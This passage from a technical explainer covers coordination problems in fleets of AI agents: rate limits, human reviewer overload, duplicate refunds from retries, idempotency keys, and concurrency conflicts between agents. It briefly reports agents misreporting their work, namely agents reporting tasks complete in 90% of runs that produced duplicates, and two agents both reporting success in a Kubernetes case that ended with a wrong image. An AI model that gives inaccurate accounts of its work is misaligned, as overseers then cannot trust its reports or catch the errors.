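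False reports of success are harder to interpret. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two test runs can have the same fault and outcome even though the agent could have discovered the truth in only one of them. For example, if an agent has recorded a refund as done but it never went out, the agent will learn this by checking with the payment provider, but not by rereading its own note in the customer's record.

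### Reviewers have a limit too

Agents also share the employees who check their work. In software development, a programmer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it joins the shared code. Companies often keep this review even after they let agents write code without step-by-step approval.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown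 to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number without human review rose about ninefold. Automated AI review grew from 19% of pull requests to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three of these a month, while the number of approvals without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had little capacity left for careful reading, and the company apparently handled the extra volume without it.

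Unlike a server that returns a 429 error, people give no automatic signal when they reach their limit, and the company's usual measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged was roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. This could mean that much of the lost review had never been necessary. The researchers take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that a merge rate means little once review becomes lenient, and that many defects and maintenance problems never lead to a reversal. They also consider the company unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output.

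Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests reviewed by humans stayed at about 80% for those without signs of AI, but fell below 30% among contributors the paper calls fleet operators. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole gap. AI-written code may also need more attention when people do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which such code took 11.8% more rounds of review. By contrast, He et al. found no increase in rounds, though AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

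### What happened to curl?

The company in that study could add automated reviewers and change its own rules. Volunteer projects have less control over how much work arrives. The open-source data transfer program curl has about 30 billion installations by its developers' estimate, and a small team handles reports of security flaws. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid rewards for valid reports.

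The share of reports to curl's bug bounty that described a real vulnerability used to be above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by curl's founder, Stenberg (2026). He blamed a surge of AI-generated reports, along with worse work by human reporters. The team had to examine at least 20 reports to find one real flaw, and some fakes took a long time to disprove. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a fake report that detailed a convincing attack and included a faked debugging session, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

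The false reports then largely disappeared, but the overload continued. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. Nearly all showed signs of AI use. In his informal poll, developers from more than two dozen other projects said they were seeing the same trend. According to Stenberg's weekly email of May 18, 2026, the project received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier.

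Better reports can mean more work, because a false report needs only a rebuttal, while a real one requires the team to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, observed that the backlog would grow unless the team handled reports about as fast as they came in. A queue that keeps growing this way has no steady state, and the server here is a few people, one of whom was already working 50-hour weeks.

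The team finally stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He expected a rush when reporting reopened, but he wrote in his weekly email of August 8, 2026, that only seven reports arrived in the first week.

curl isn't an example of an ungated fleet, because many of these reports came from separate people using AI tools. But its maintainers faced the same problem as the company's reviewers. AI had made submissions much cheaper to produce without making them equally cheap to check. curl had less trouble with pull requests, because about 200 automated test jobs check each one before a person spends time on it.

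### Are limits an obstacle or a safeguard?

To an agent's operator, a limit may seem to block useful work for no good reason. The retailer's customers are owed their refunds, and the payment provider may have plenty of spare capacity. Closing curl's intake could also have kept out reports of real vulnerabilities, about four or five in a month at one report a day with 15% confirmed. According to Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the project later moved its next release forward to October 14, 2026, after a report revealed only its third high-severity flaw since 2021. A similar report in July would have had to wait until intake reopened.

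The same limit can contain the damage when agents are wrong. Suppose a mistake in the refund policy makes every $40 refund an error. Without a limit, the fleet loses $960,000 an hour. A quota of 10,000 refunds a day caps the day's loss at $400,000, but the fleet reaches that cap in 25 minutes, probably before anyone notices. A token bucket that holds 100 tokens and adds 10,000 evenly over the day would allow about 517 refunds in the first hour, losing around $20,700. But it would also hold the fleet to about 417 refunds an hour on a normal day, little more than twice what one approver can handle.

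A limit on requests is still a crude safeguard, since one request can refund $40 or $40,000. If an agent and an employee use the same account, the quota that stops the agent's wrong refunds may also stop the employee from reversing them. Separate limits for the agents would help, and the company can set these without waiting for the provider.

A fleet of agents that stayed within a provider's limits during its trial may exceed them later without speeding up, because the provider can change the limits. GitHub paused new sign-ups for individual plans of Copilot, its AI programming assistant, and tightened usage limits. It attributed the change to long, parallel agent sessions that used far more computing power than the plans were designed for. A handful of requests could cost more than the price of a plan, according to a GitHub statement quoted by Flores in *GitHub Weekly*. GitHub gave different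 reasons for other recent changes, which also apply to agents. Its *Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests* (2025) cited scraping, the automated copying of content, and the company said its 2025 changes to query limits and timeouts were meant to keep the service reliable.

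## How do agents carry out the same action twice?

When a payment provider refuses a refund because of a rate limit, the agent learns that no money has moved. A timeout is harder to interpret. If the agent asks for a $40 refund and gets no reply, it can't tell which of three things has happened.

| What happened to the request | If the agent sends it again | If the agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the provider | One refund | No refund |
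| It went through, but the reply got lost | Two refunds | One refund |
| It is still in a queue and will go through later | Two refunds | One refund |

Repeating the request could pay the customer twice, but not repeating it could leave them unpaid. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat does no harm. An agent that retries without either may still get the right result, but only by luck.

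### Why can't the agent just check?

The obvious solution is to check the customer's refunds before trying again. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by running nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers or announcing a software release. In most runs, one of the services was set to malfunction in a specific way, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect.

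When an action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%.

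Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that an agent completes a task without ever repeating it. If a refund request never arrives, the agent has to send another or the customer gets no refund. Suppose the agent always resends within ten minutes. During that time, a request that will take effect after an hour looks the same as one that never arrived, so the agent resends it too, and the customer gets two refunds.

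Waiting helps only if the service guarantees that no request takes effect after a certain time. In Li's tests, when late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When they took effect after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 minutes.

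An agent can also check for an action that has already happened and not find it, because some services update their lists a few minutes late. Agents that checked after a lost reply and then resent the request caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the list was late, compared with 0.8% when it was current. Across all the faults in which an action took effect, the strongest models duplicated about 30% of the unprotected writes they could check, but only 13% of those they couldn't, where they usually asked a human.

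These services were simulated, and every task told the agents to do each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% even for faults that a check could have resolved. The agents also reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so a team that relies on their reports would miss most of the duplicates.

Sometimes the agent can't check whether a request took effect before it goes out again, because many software libraries resend automatically after a timeout and show the model only the final reply. In Li's tests, automatic resending cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A retry rule had fixed timeouts in Mazumder and Lia's tests, but Li points out that such tests measure whether the agent completes its task and don't track whether a write that seemed to fail took effect. An approval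 gate doesn't prevent these duplicates, because the library can send several refunds after one approval.

### How many duplicates would the retailer get?

If 0.1% of writes end in an ambiguous timeout, the supervised agents' 1,440 writes in an eight-hour day produce about 1.4 such cases, and the fleet's 576,000 writes in 24 hours produce 576. An employee can easily look up one or two refunds with the payment provider, but at ten minutes each, looking up 576 would take 96 hours of work every day.

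The number of duplicates depends on the cause. If the replies got lost, Li's 0.5% rate would produce one duplicate every four or five months in the trial and about three a day across the fleet. If the requests were late, the 56% rate would produce about 0.8 a day in the trial and more than 320 a day across the fleet. These rates come from a test, so they indicate only the rough size of the difference.

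Heavy traffic makes late requests more common. In the single-server model used earlier, the chance that a request takes longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)t), where μ is the service's capacity and λ is the arrival rate. Suppose the service can finish ten requests a second and the agents' software gives up after two seconds.

| Requests an hour | Chance of a timeout | Timeouts an hour |
|---|---|---|
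| 180 | One in 440 million | Practically none |
| 24,000 | 0.13% | About 30 |
| 32,400 | 13.5% | About 4,400 |

All of these requests are still in the queue when the agents give up on them. Unless the service drops requests whose sender has stopped waiting, they will take effect later, so checking before retrying fails in these cases. Retries then lengthen the queue. The constant 0.1% is therefore optimistic, and a trial that happened to have a few lost replies would suggest that careful agents handle timeouts well.

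### Duplicates without a timeout

Some duplicates occur even though no agent encounters an error. A customer's complaint might generate a message that starts an agent. Many messaging systems send a message again if they get no acknowledgement, perhaps because the reply was lost, and the second message can start another agent. Both agents then work on the same complaint, and each correctly issues one refund.

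The network between an agent and a service can also deliver one request twice. The agent gets an ordinary confirmation, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate. In Li's tests, the six strongest models all ended up with duplicates in about three quarters of these runs, so better judgment didn't help.

Two agents can also take the same complaint from a queue. Suppose an agent marks the oldest complaint as taken two seconds after reading the queue. With two writes per complaint, the supervised agents start one complaint every 40 seconds, so a second agent reads the queue during those two seconds at most one time in 20. The fleet starts 3.3 complaints a second, so six or seven other agents see the same complaint as the oldest. The company can prevent this by having the database check that the complaint is free and mark it as taken in a single operation, so that only one agent succeeds.

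An agent may also repeat its own work after a restart. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state that it can return to after a crash. Returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as issuing a refund. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, restored an agent to a checkpoint from just before a bank transfer it had already made. The simulated bank carried out the transfer a second time in all ten trials, but in none of the ten trials without a restart.

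Evidence from real deployments is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects of tool calls in the user communities of 12 frameworks and coding assistants. These include duplicate emails, repeated charges, and a tool in Claude Code that ran a second time after the user approved it. The reports show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often. A Red Hat article describes an agent whose request to open a support ticket kept timing out after the ticket had been created. Automatic retries produced 43 duplicate tickets, each of which triggered an email. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but Red Hat sells the kind of infrastructure it describes as missing, and the article doesn't identify the company involved.

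### How an idempotency key works

Some actions are idempotent by nature, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a customer's address to 12 Mill Road is idempotent, unless someone else changes the address between the two requests. Sending $40 is not, because a repeat sends another $40. An idempotency key is a unique label, usually a long random string, that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can treat a second request with the same key as a repeat of the first.

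The payment company Stripe documents its version in *Idempotent requests* and *Advanced error handling*. Suppose the retailer's software creates a key and sends it with a $40 refund request. Stripe hasn't seen the key before, so it issues the refund and stores the response with the key. If the response gets lost, the software sends the same request with the same key. Stripe finds the key and returns the stored response, marked as a replay, without issuing a second refund.

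If the first request is still running, Stripe answers the second with the status code 409, meaning the software should wait and retry with the same key. Keys therefore work against late requests, where checking fails. If the second request has the same key but asks for a different amount, such as $45, Stripe returns an error. Jena and Dalal (2025) propose much the same procedure in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft for a common web standard. The service can calculate a fingerprint from each request's contents to detect when a key has been reused for a different request, and should reject that request with the status code 422.

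A key has limits even when the sender uses it correctly. In the main version of its service, Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and a repeat after that can send a second refund. A fleet that stops on Friday with unresolved refunds therefore can't safely resend them on Monday. Stripe also stores server errors, so if the first attempt ended in an error after the money had gone out, every repeat returns the same error, and someone has to look up the refund to learn whether it went through.

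Many tools don't accept idempotency keys. Tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol can at least carry a label called idempotentHint. The label means that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and a tool without it is treated as unsafe to repeat (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Nothing enforces the label, so an agent's software should rely on it only when the tool comes from a trusted provider.

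A tool's name can also mislead. Conference slides by Munjal describe a tool called "ensure_user" that sounded harmless to repeat but replaced the user's access key on every call, so three retries locked out three connected systems. This too is an anecdote, but a developer could easily have labelled such a tool idempotent.

### What if the agent writes a different request?

Idempotency keys were designed for ordinary programs, which can store a request and resend it unchanged. A language model may write a new request instead. After a restart, the agent might describe the refund as "late delivery" instead of "parcel arrived late", recalculate the amount as $38, or make up a new key. If the wording or amount changes but the key doesn't, the service returns an error, which at least prevents a second payment, but if the key is new, the service processes the request as a separate refund.

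In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the bank checked for repeated reference numbers, but the restored agent generated a new number each time, so the check didn't catch the repeated action. Removing randomness from the model's settings doesn't reliably make the agent reuse the same number, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

Agents handle keys much better when nothing interrupts them. Li ran a version of the test in which every write accepted a key. Agents supplied a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. There were no duplicates in the 432 late-request cases where the agent resent a request with its original key. The duplicates came from 68% of the 56 cases where the first attempt had no key and from both cases where the agent changed the key.

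Wording alone can make a model choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and also showed it an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the rest unresolved. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes. The test covered four software tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. It is still a reason not to leave the choice of key to the model.

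### Tying the key to the refund

The retailer's software can instead derive the key from the business event, such as "refund for item 2 of order 58213". A restarted agent then gets the same key, and so do two agents handling the same complaint. Stripe suggests a similar method, such as using a shopping cart's ID, and advises storing the key so that it survives a restart. The software should also store the exact request and resend it unchanged, so a reworded description doesn't cause an error.

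If the key used to detect duplicate refunds is based on the complaint, a customer who complains twice about the same item could get two refunds. Basing the key on the item would prevent this, but it would also block a legitimate second refund if the first covered only part of the price. Whichever the company chooses, the key shouldn't depend on the wording or the amount, since a model is likely to change those between attempts.

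However, keys only work within one service. If an agent gives up on a refund and issues store credit through another tool, the payment provider can't detect the overlap from its record of keys. The retailer can detect it with a uniqueness constraint in its own database, a rule that rejects a second record with the same value, in this case a second compensation for the same item. Each agent must create the record before it sends either a refund or store credit.

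Companies can also give agents time-limited claims on tasks. If an agent claims a complaint for ten minutes, other agents leave it alone until the claim expires. If the first agent crashes, another can then take over. But if the first agent is only slow, it may still be working when the second one starts. In a trial where agents wait 67 minutes for approval, every ten-minute claim expires before the refund goes out. Claims therefore reduce duplicate work, but companies still need a key or a constraint to prevent duplicate refunds.

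| Safeguard | Duplicates it prevents | Duplicates it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Key made by the agent | Retries that reuse the key | After a restart, or from two agents |
| Key derived from the event | Retries, restarts and two agents on one complaint | Through another service, or after the key expires |
| Uniqueness constraint | A second record for the same item, at any time | From retries after the record exists, unless they carry a key |
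| Time-limited claim | Two agents starting together | From an agent that outlasts its claim |

### Recording and undoing actions

A retailer can prevent duplicate refunds and still not know whether a refund went out. Xu's preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested the two separately by crashing or replaying an agent's actions. Software that recorded each action before sending it, used keys, and checked with the service after a crash repeated none of 200 actions. Simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu removed only the check after a crash, the software still repeated nothing, but in all 100 cases where the action had succeeded before the crash, it couldn't tell that the action had succeeded.

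The full version completed about one-seventh as many actions per unit of time as the simplest. Xu replayed stored model responses, so the comparison leaves out the time a model takes to generate each action. An agent that needs 30 seconds per step would probably slow down much less. Because the responses were stored, the test also didn't cover agents that reword their requests.

Other researchers have adapted the saga, an older database technique that splits a long job into steps and gives each a compensating action to reverse it. Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) records which operations depend on which others, so the system can work out what to reverse when one fails. It also validates logged operations independently and keeps the state of the job separate from the agents' prompts and reasoning. A restarted agent whose memory predates a refund could, in principle, find the refund in the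 saved state. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses compensating actions to repair conflicts between agents.

Li lists four more systems from 2026 that provide transactional or compensating execution: Atomix, Cordon, DART and Agentic Transaction. AgentRewind also lets an agent return to an earlier state, but it treats outside calls as irreversible and replays their results from a log. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar log, plus a second model that compares each request made after a restart with the agent's earlier actions. If only the wording or reference number differs, the system returns the old result. If the recipient differs, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They haven't tested this design, and the second model could misjudge a request.

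Correcting a duplicate action afterward is a poor substitute for preventing it when the action affects people outside the company. Reversing a second $40 refund means taking money back from a customer, who may already have spent it, and an agent can't unsend an email. Li's test therefore counts a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it.

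## How do agents overwrite or invalidate each other's work?

An idempotency key stops an agent from repeating an action, but it doesn't help when two agents take different actions that are each correct. Suppose one agent gives a customer $20 of store credit for a late parcel while another gives the same customer $30 for a broken lamp. If both read the old balance before either writes a new one, the customer gets only one of the credits.

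Database engineers call this a lost update and have names for related conflicts too. The table shows how three of them could happen between two of the retailer's agents, A and B.

| Time | Lost update | Stale read | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A reads store credit of $50 | A reads the address, 12 Mill Road | A reads that the customer has had $40 in refunds this month |
| 20 s | B reads store credit of $50 | B changes the address to 9 Elm Street | B reads the same $40 |
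| 60 s | A adds $20 and writes $70 | A sends a replacement to 12 Mill Road | A records a $50 refund on one order |
| 80 s | B adds $30 and writes $80 | | B records a $50 refund on another order |
| Result | $80 instead of $100 | Parcel goes to the old address | $140 in refunds, over a limit of $100 |

In a lost update, one agent's write erases another's without raising an error. In a stale read, every write survives, but an agent acts on a value that is no longer true. In write skew, the agents read the same information, write to different records, and together break a rule that neither would have broken alone. Checking each record's version before writing to it wouldn't prevent write skew, because no other agent has changed that record.

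The usual standard of correctness is serializability, meaning the result must match what the agents would have produced by running one at a time, in some order. The lost update fails this test because running the agents in either order would have left $100 of credit. The write skew also fails, because whichever agent ran second would have seen $90 in refunds and stopped. The stale read passes, because the parcel would still have gone to Mill Road if A had finished before B started. Serializability therefore rules out only harm caused by overlapping work, and a stale read violates it when each agent misses a change the other made.

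### A measured failure on a live cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded such a failure on a Kubernetes cluster in their work on CoAgent. Kubernetes runs each service from an image, a packaged copy of its program, and a faulty update had left three services on the wrong image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B was told to prepare a canary for one of them, called geo, by copying its current image. A canary is a trial copy of a service that later takes a small share of the live traffic.

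Agent A listed the services and found the three wrong images. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read geo's image, which was still wrong, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list but not the canary, which hadn't existed when A made the list. Both agents reported success.

If the agents had run one after the other, the canary would have ended up with the right image in either order. With A first, B would have copied the repaired image, and with B first, A would have found four wrong images and repaired them all. The canary actually got the wrong image, which matches neither order. The error raised no alarm because the canary wasn't running yet, and the bad image would have reached customers at the next release.

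Lyu and colleagues say that a stronger model would not have acted differently. That may be an overstatement, because A's closing check listed the canary and A dismissed it as outside the incident. A more thorough agent might have looked at the canary's image. But B had no comparable hint, and a company can't count on every agent to investigate objects outside its task.

### Why is the conflict window so long?

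The expected number of conflicts, λ²w/K, grows with the conflict window w, and most of an agent's window is time the model spends generating text. Yang and colleagues give an example from programming. One agent reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Before it finishes, another agent renames the function, so the first agent's code doesn't work.

The window between an agent's read and its write can also last longer than a single step. A value the agent reads stays in its context (the text the model works from), and the agent keeps relying on it until something prompts it to read again. The agent may therefore base a write in the thirtieth minute of a task on a value it read in the first.

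Agents also search whole code repositories or list everything in a cluster before they change one item. The fleet's 4% chance of a conflict per write is based on each agent reading only one record. If an agent reads 20 records first, the chance that at least one changes before it writes rises to about 55%, compared with 0.6% at supervised pace. Software that only compares versions can't identify which of these changes matter to the agent's task.

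Faster models narrow the window for conflicts, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the gain shrinks if a company uses the extra speed to get more done. If agents work twice as fast and make twice as many writes, the chance of a conflict per write stays the same and the total number of conflicts doubles.

### Approval as an accidental lock

A supervised trial with one agent reveals almost none of these conflicts, because no other agent can change a record while the first one waits for approval. The approval gate unintentionally works like a lock on the whole database.

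The protection fails once a second agent joins, even if one person still approves every write in turn. In the lost-update example, the approver accepts a request to set the customer's credit to $70, then accepts another to set it to $80. Both agents read the credit as $50 before the first approval, so the second write erases the first agent's change even though the writes happen one at a time. To catch the conflict, the software has to check the record's version after the approval, as part of the write.

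An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 shows the same weakness in automation that involved no AI and no approver. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that maintain the network addresses of its database service, DynamoDB. A Planner keeps producing new plans, each listing the machines that should receive traffic, and three independent Enactors apply them. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

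On October 19, one Enactor passed this check and then was unusually delayed. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The delayed Enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one at the service's main address in the Northern Virginia region. The second Enactor had just started a routine clean-up of outdated plans and deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. That removed every network address for the service in the region and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Customers couldn't open new connections for more than two and a half hours, until engineers restored the addresses by hand.

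Each Enactor made its changes in transactions, so no single update was half-finished. But it ran the check only once, at the start, and made the writes later. Comparing plan numbers inside each transaction would have rejected the old plan. The defect had stayed hidden because Enactors normally finish quickly, and only a rare delay exposed it. AI agents, however, normally have a delay between checking and writing.

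### Locking and optimistic control

Two-phase locking is the standard way to guarantee a serializable result. An agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads, which lets others read but not write, and an exclusive lock on everything it writes. It holds all its locks until it finishes.

Locks work well on the retailer's quiet records but not on its busy ones. In the earlier example, where 100 busy records receive half of all writes, the other 9,900 receive about 1.2 an hour each. If every agent locked a record for its 60-second window, each quiet record would be locked 2% of the time, and other agents would rarely have to wait. The busy records receive 120 writes an hour each, but one-minute locks allow only 60, so the queue for each busy record would grow for as long as the fleet ran.

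Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, hit this limit when its agents coordinated through a shared file protected by a lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, and gives the figure as one to three in a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*. One would expect a throughput of two or three if each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its working time. Some of the slowdown came from misuse, as agents forgot to release the lock, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it.

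Locks can also cause deadlocks. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary task with two-phase locking, both agents began by reading widely and held shared locks on what they had read. B then couldn't create the canary, because it fell within the range A had locked, and A couldn't repair geo, because B had a lock on it. After about 16 seconds, neither could continue. The software cancelled B's work and let A finish, and B started over.

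Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without waiting for locks. When an agent is ready to finish, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, the system rejects the work and the agent starts over. This suits systems where conflicts are rare. On the retailer's busy records, it allows no more writes than locking does, because each successful write has to start from a read made after the previous successful write. With a 60-second window, that again means at most 60 writes an hour, and the company also pays for the failed attempts.

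In the canary task, B began by reading the entire cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. The system threw out about 32 seconds of B's work, although only one value in it was out of date. Cursor also tried optimistic control and found it simpler and more robust than locks. Its agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead, which Lin attributes to the fact that no agent was responsible for the whole project.

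### How does the system know what an agent has read?

An ordinary version check covers only the record that an agent is about to change, so it would miss both the write skew at the retailer and the canary. *S-Bus* addresses this with a server that logs every item each agent fetches. When an agent tries to save its work, the server checks the agent's log and rejects the save if any item in it has changed.

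In one example, several agents are fixing a bug and all read a shared description of the database. One agent then changes the description to a different kind of database. Without the log, the others finish their parts for the wrong database, and no error appears. In a test where agents planned data pipelines, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated view when the check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on.

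In the main test, the log captured only 26.1% of the items an agent relied on in a given step, because agents also use things they read earlier and still have in their context. Keeping the log for a whole session captures more, but probably less than 70% of what agents use. So the 638 clean saves were clean only with respect to reads the server could see.

Preserving every agent's contribution can also do harm. In another *S-Bus* test, all the agents wrote to one shared text. Every final text contradicted itself when all contributions were kept, compared with 85.6% when later writes replaced earlier ones, because overwriting had removed some of the disagreements.

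### Dividing the work, or copying it

A company can instead divide the records among its agents so that no two write to the same one. If the retailer sends all of a customer's complaints to one agent, which handles them one at a time, none of the conflicts in the first table can arise between agents. Rules that span customers, such as a limit on stock or on the day's total refunds, still need a separate safeguard. Agents that write to different records can also fail because of what they read, as happened in the canary case, where no two agents wrote to the same object.

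Some work is also hard to divide. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, but compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so the sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

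Carlini solved this by dividing the task among the agents. A new test used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and used the agents' compiler for the rest. Each agent then looked for bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding them required another technique.

Fork-and-merge gives each agent its own copy of the shared files and combines the copies later. Programmers work this way with Git, which merges changes to different lines automatically and reports a conflict when two people change the same lines. Yang and colleagues cite a system called CAID, which scored 63.3% with separate copies and checks at the merge, 57.2% with a single agent, and 55.5% when its agents shared one workspace.

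*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one new feature each to add to the same open-source program. The agents worked in separate copies and could message each other. A pair passed only if the copies merged and the combined program passed the tests for both features. Across 652 tasks, pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 25%, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the pass rate. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

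On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop would happen even without conflict if each extra agent brought an extra feature that could fail. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, a 68.6% success rate with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured drop is steeper, so coordination probably got worse. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

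Software can also merge simultaneous edits so that every copy ends up identical and no one sees a conflict. Pugachev (2025) tested this in *CodeCRDT* with up to five agents and six small programming tasks, and none of the 600 runs had a failed merge. Working in parallel ranged from 21.1% faster to 39.4% slower than working in sequence, partly because parallel agents wrote up to nearly three times as much code. The merged programs could still define the same thing twice or mix incompatible types. Based on 60 inspected runs, Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had such problems, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures are inconsistent, so the true rate is unclear.

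Agents can't each work on a private copy of a system that exists only once, such as a running cluster or a customer's bank account.

### Notify-and-repair

CoAgent relies on the agents to deal with conflicts. It puts them in a fixed order when they start. When an agent reads data, it sees changes made by agents ahead of it in the order but not by those behind it. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent of the new value. The later agent then decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the parts that depended on the old value.

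Writes can also land in the wrong order. If an agent near the front of the order writes to an object late, CoAgent can undo what the agents behind it have done to that object, then apply the writes in the right order. To make this possible, before it acts, every tool has to supply a way to reverse its action.

Notices go only from earlier agents in the order to later ones, because agents that notified each other in both directions might never finish. Suppose x and y both start at 8. A has to set x to half of y, and B has to set y to half of x. Both write 4. Each then receives notice of the other's change and writes 2, then 1, and so on. If A comes first in the order, A sets x to 4 and is done. B receives notice of the new value, sets y to 2 and stops, just as if it had started after A finished.

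In the canary task, B learned about A's repair to geo as soon as it happened. B reread the image and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's write. The rest of B's work was still valid.

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a real Kubernetes cluster, running each method ten times on each pair. Speeds in the table are relative to running the two agents one after the other.

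| Method | Average speed | Canary task | Trouble across all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 1 | 50.2 s, correct | No parallel work |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s, wrong | Only 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s, correct | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s, correct | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the tokens |
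| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s, correct | About 5% of trials failed, 1.15 times the tokens |

Locking and optimistic concurrency control made the results far more reliable but removed almost all the benefit of using a second agent, while CoAgent kept most of it.

The 13% comes from tasks designed to conflict, so it isn't an estimate of how uncoordinated agents do in general. The original tasks didn't conflict, so Lyu and colleagues wrote a second task for each one that would. They tested only one model, DeepSeek v4 flash, with two agents at a time. With 200 agents, there would be many more notices to judge, and nobody has measured how well agents would cope.

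CoAgent guarantees a serializable result only if each agent can complete its task alone, every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and writes, and each agent that gets a notice correctly judges what the change affects. The last condition failed in five of CoAgent's 100 trials. If the retailer's agents also misjudged 5% of the fleet's 960 conflicts an hour, 48 an hour would go unrepaired.

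Requiring declared tools is a burden for agents that normally use a command line, where one command can touch almost anything. In CoAgent, a separate agent builds these tools when other agents ask for them. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks. The working agent passed 63 of those tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that had only the command line. The experiment tested the tools without conflicts between working agents.

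CoAgent holds payments, emails and other irreversible actions until every agent earlier in the sequence has finished. At the retailer, one stuck agent could therefore hold up every refund behind it.

### Are these just database problems?

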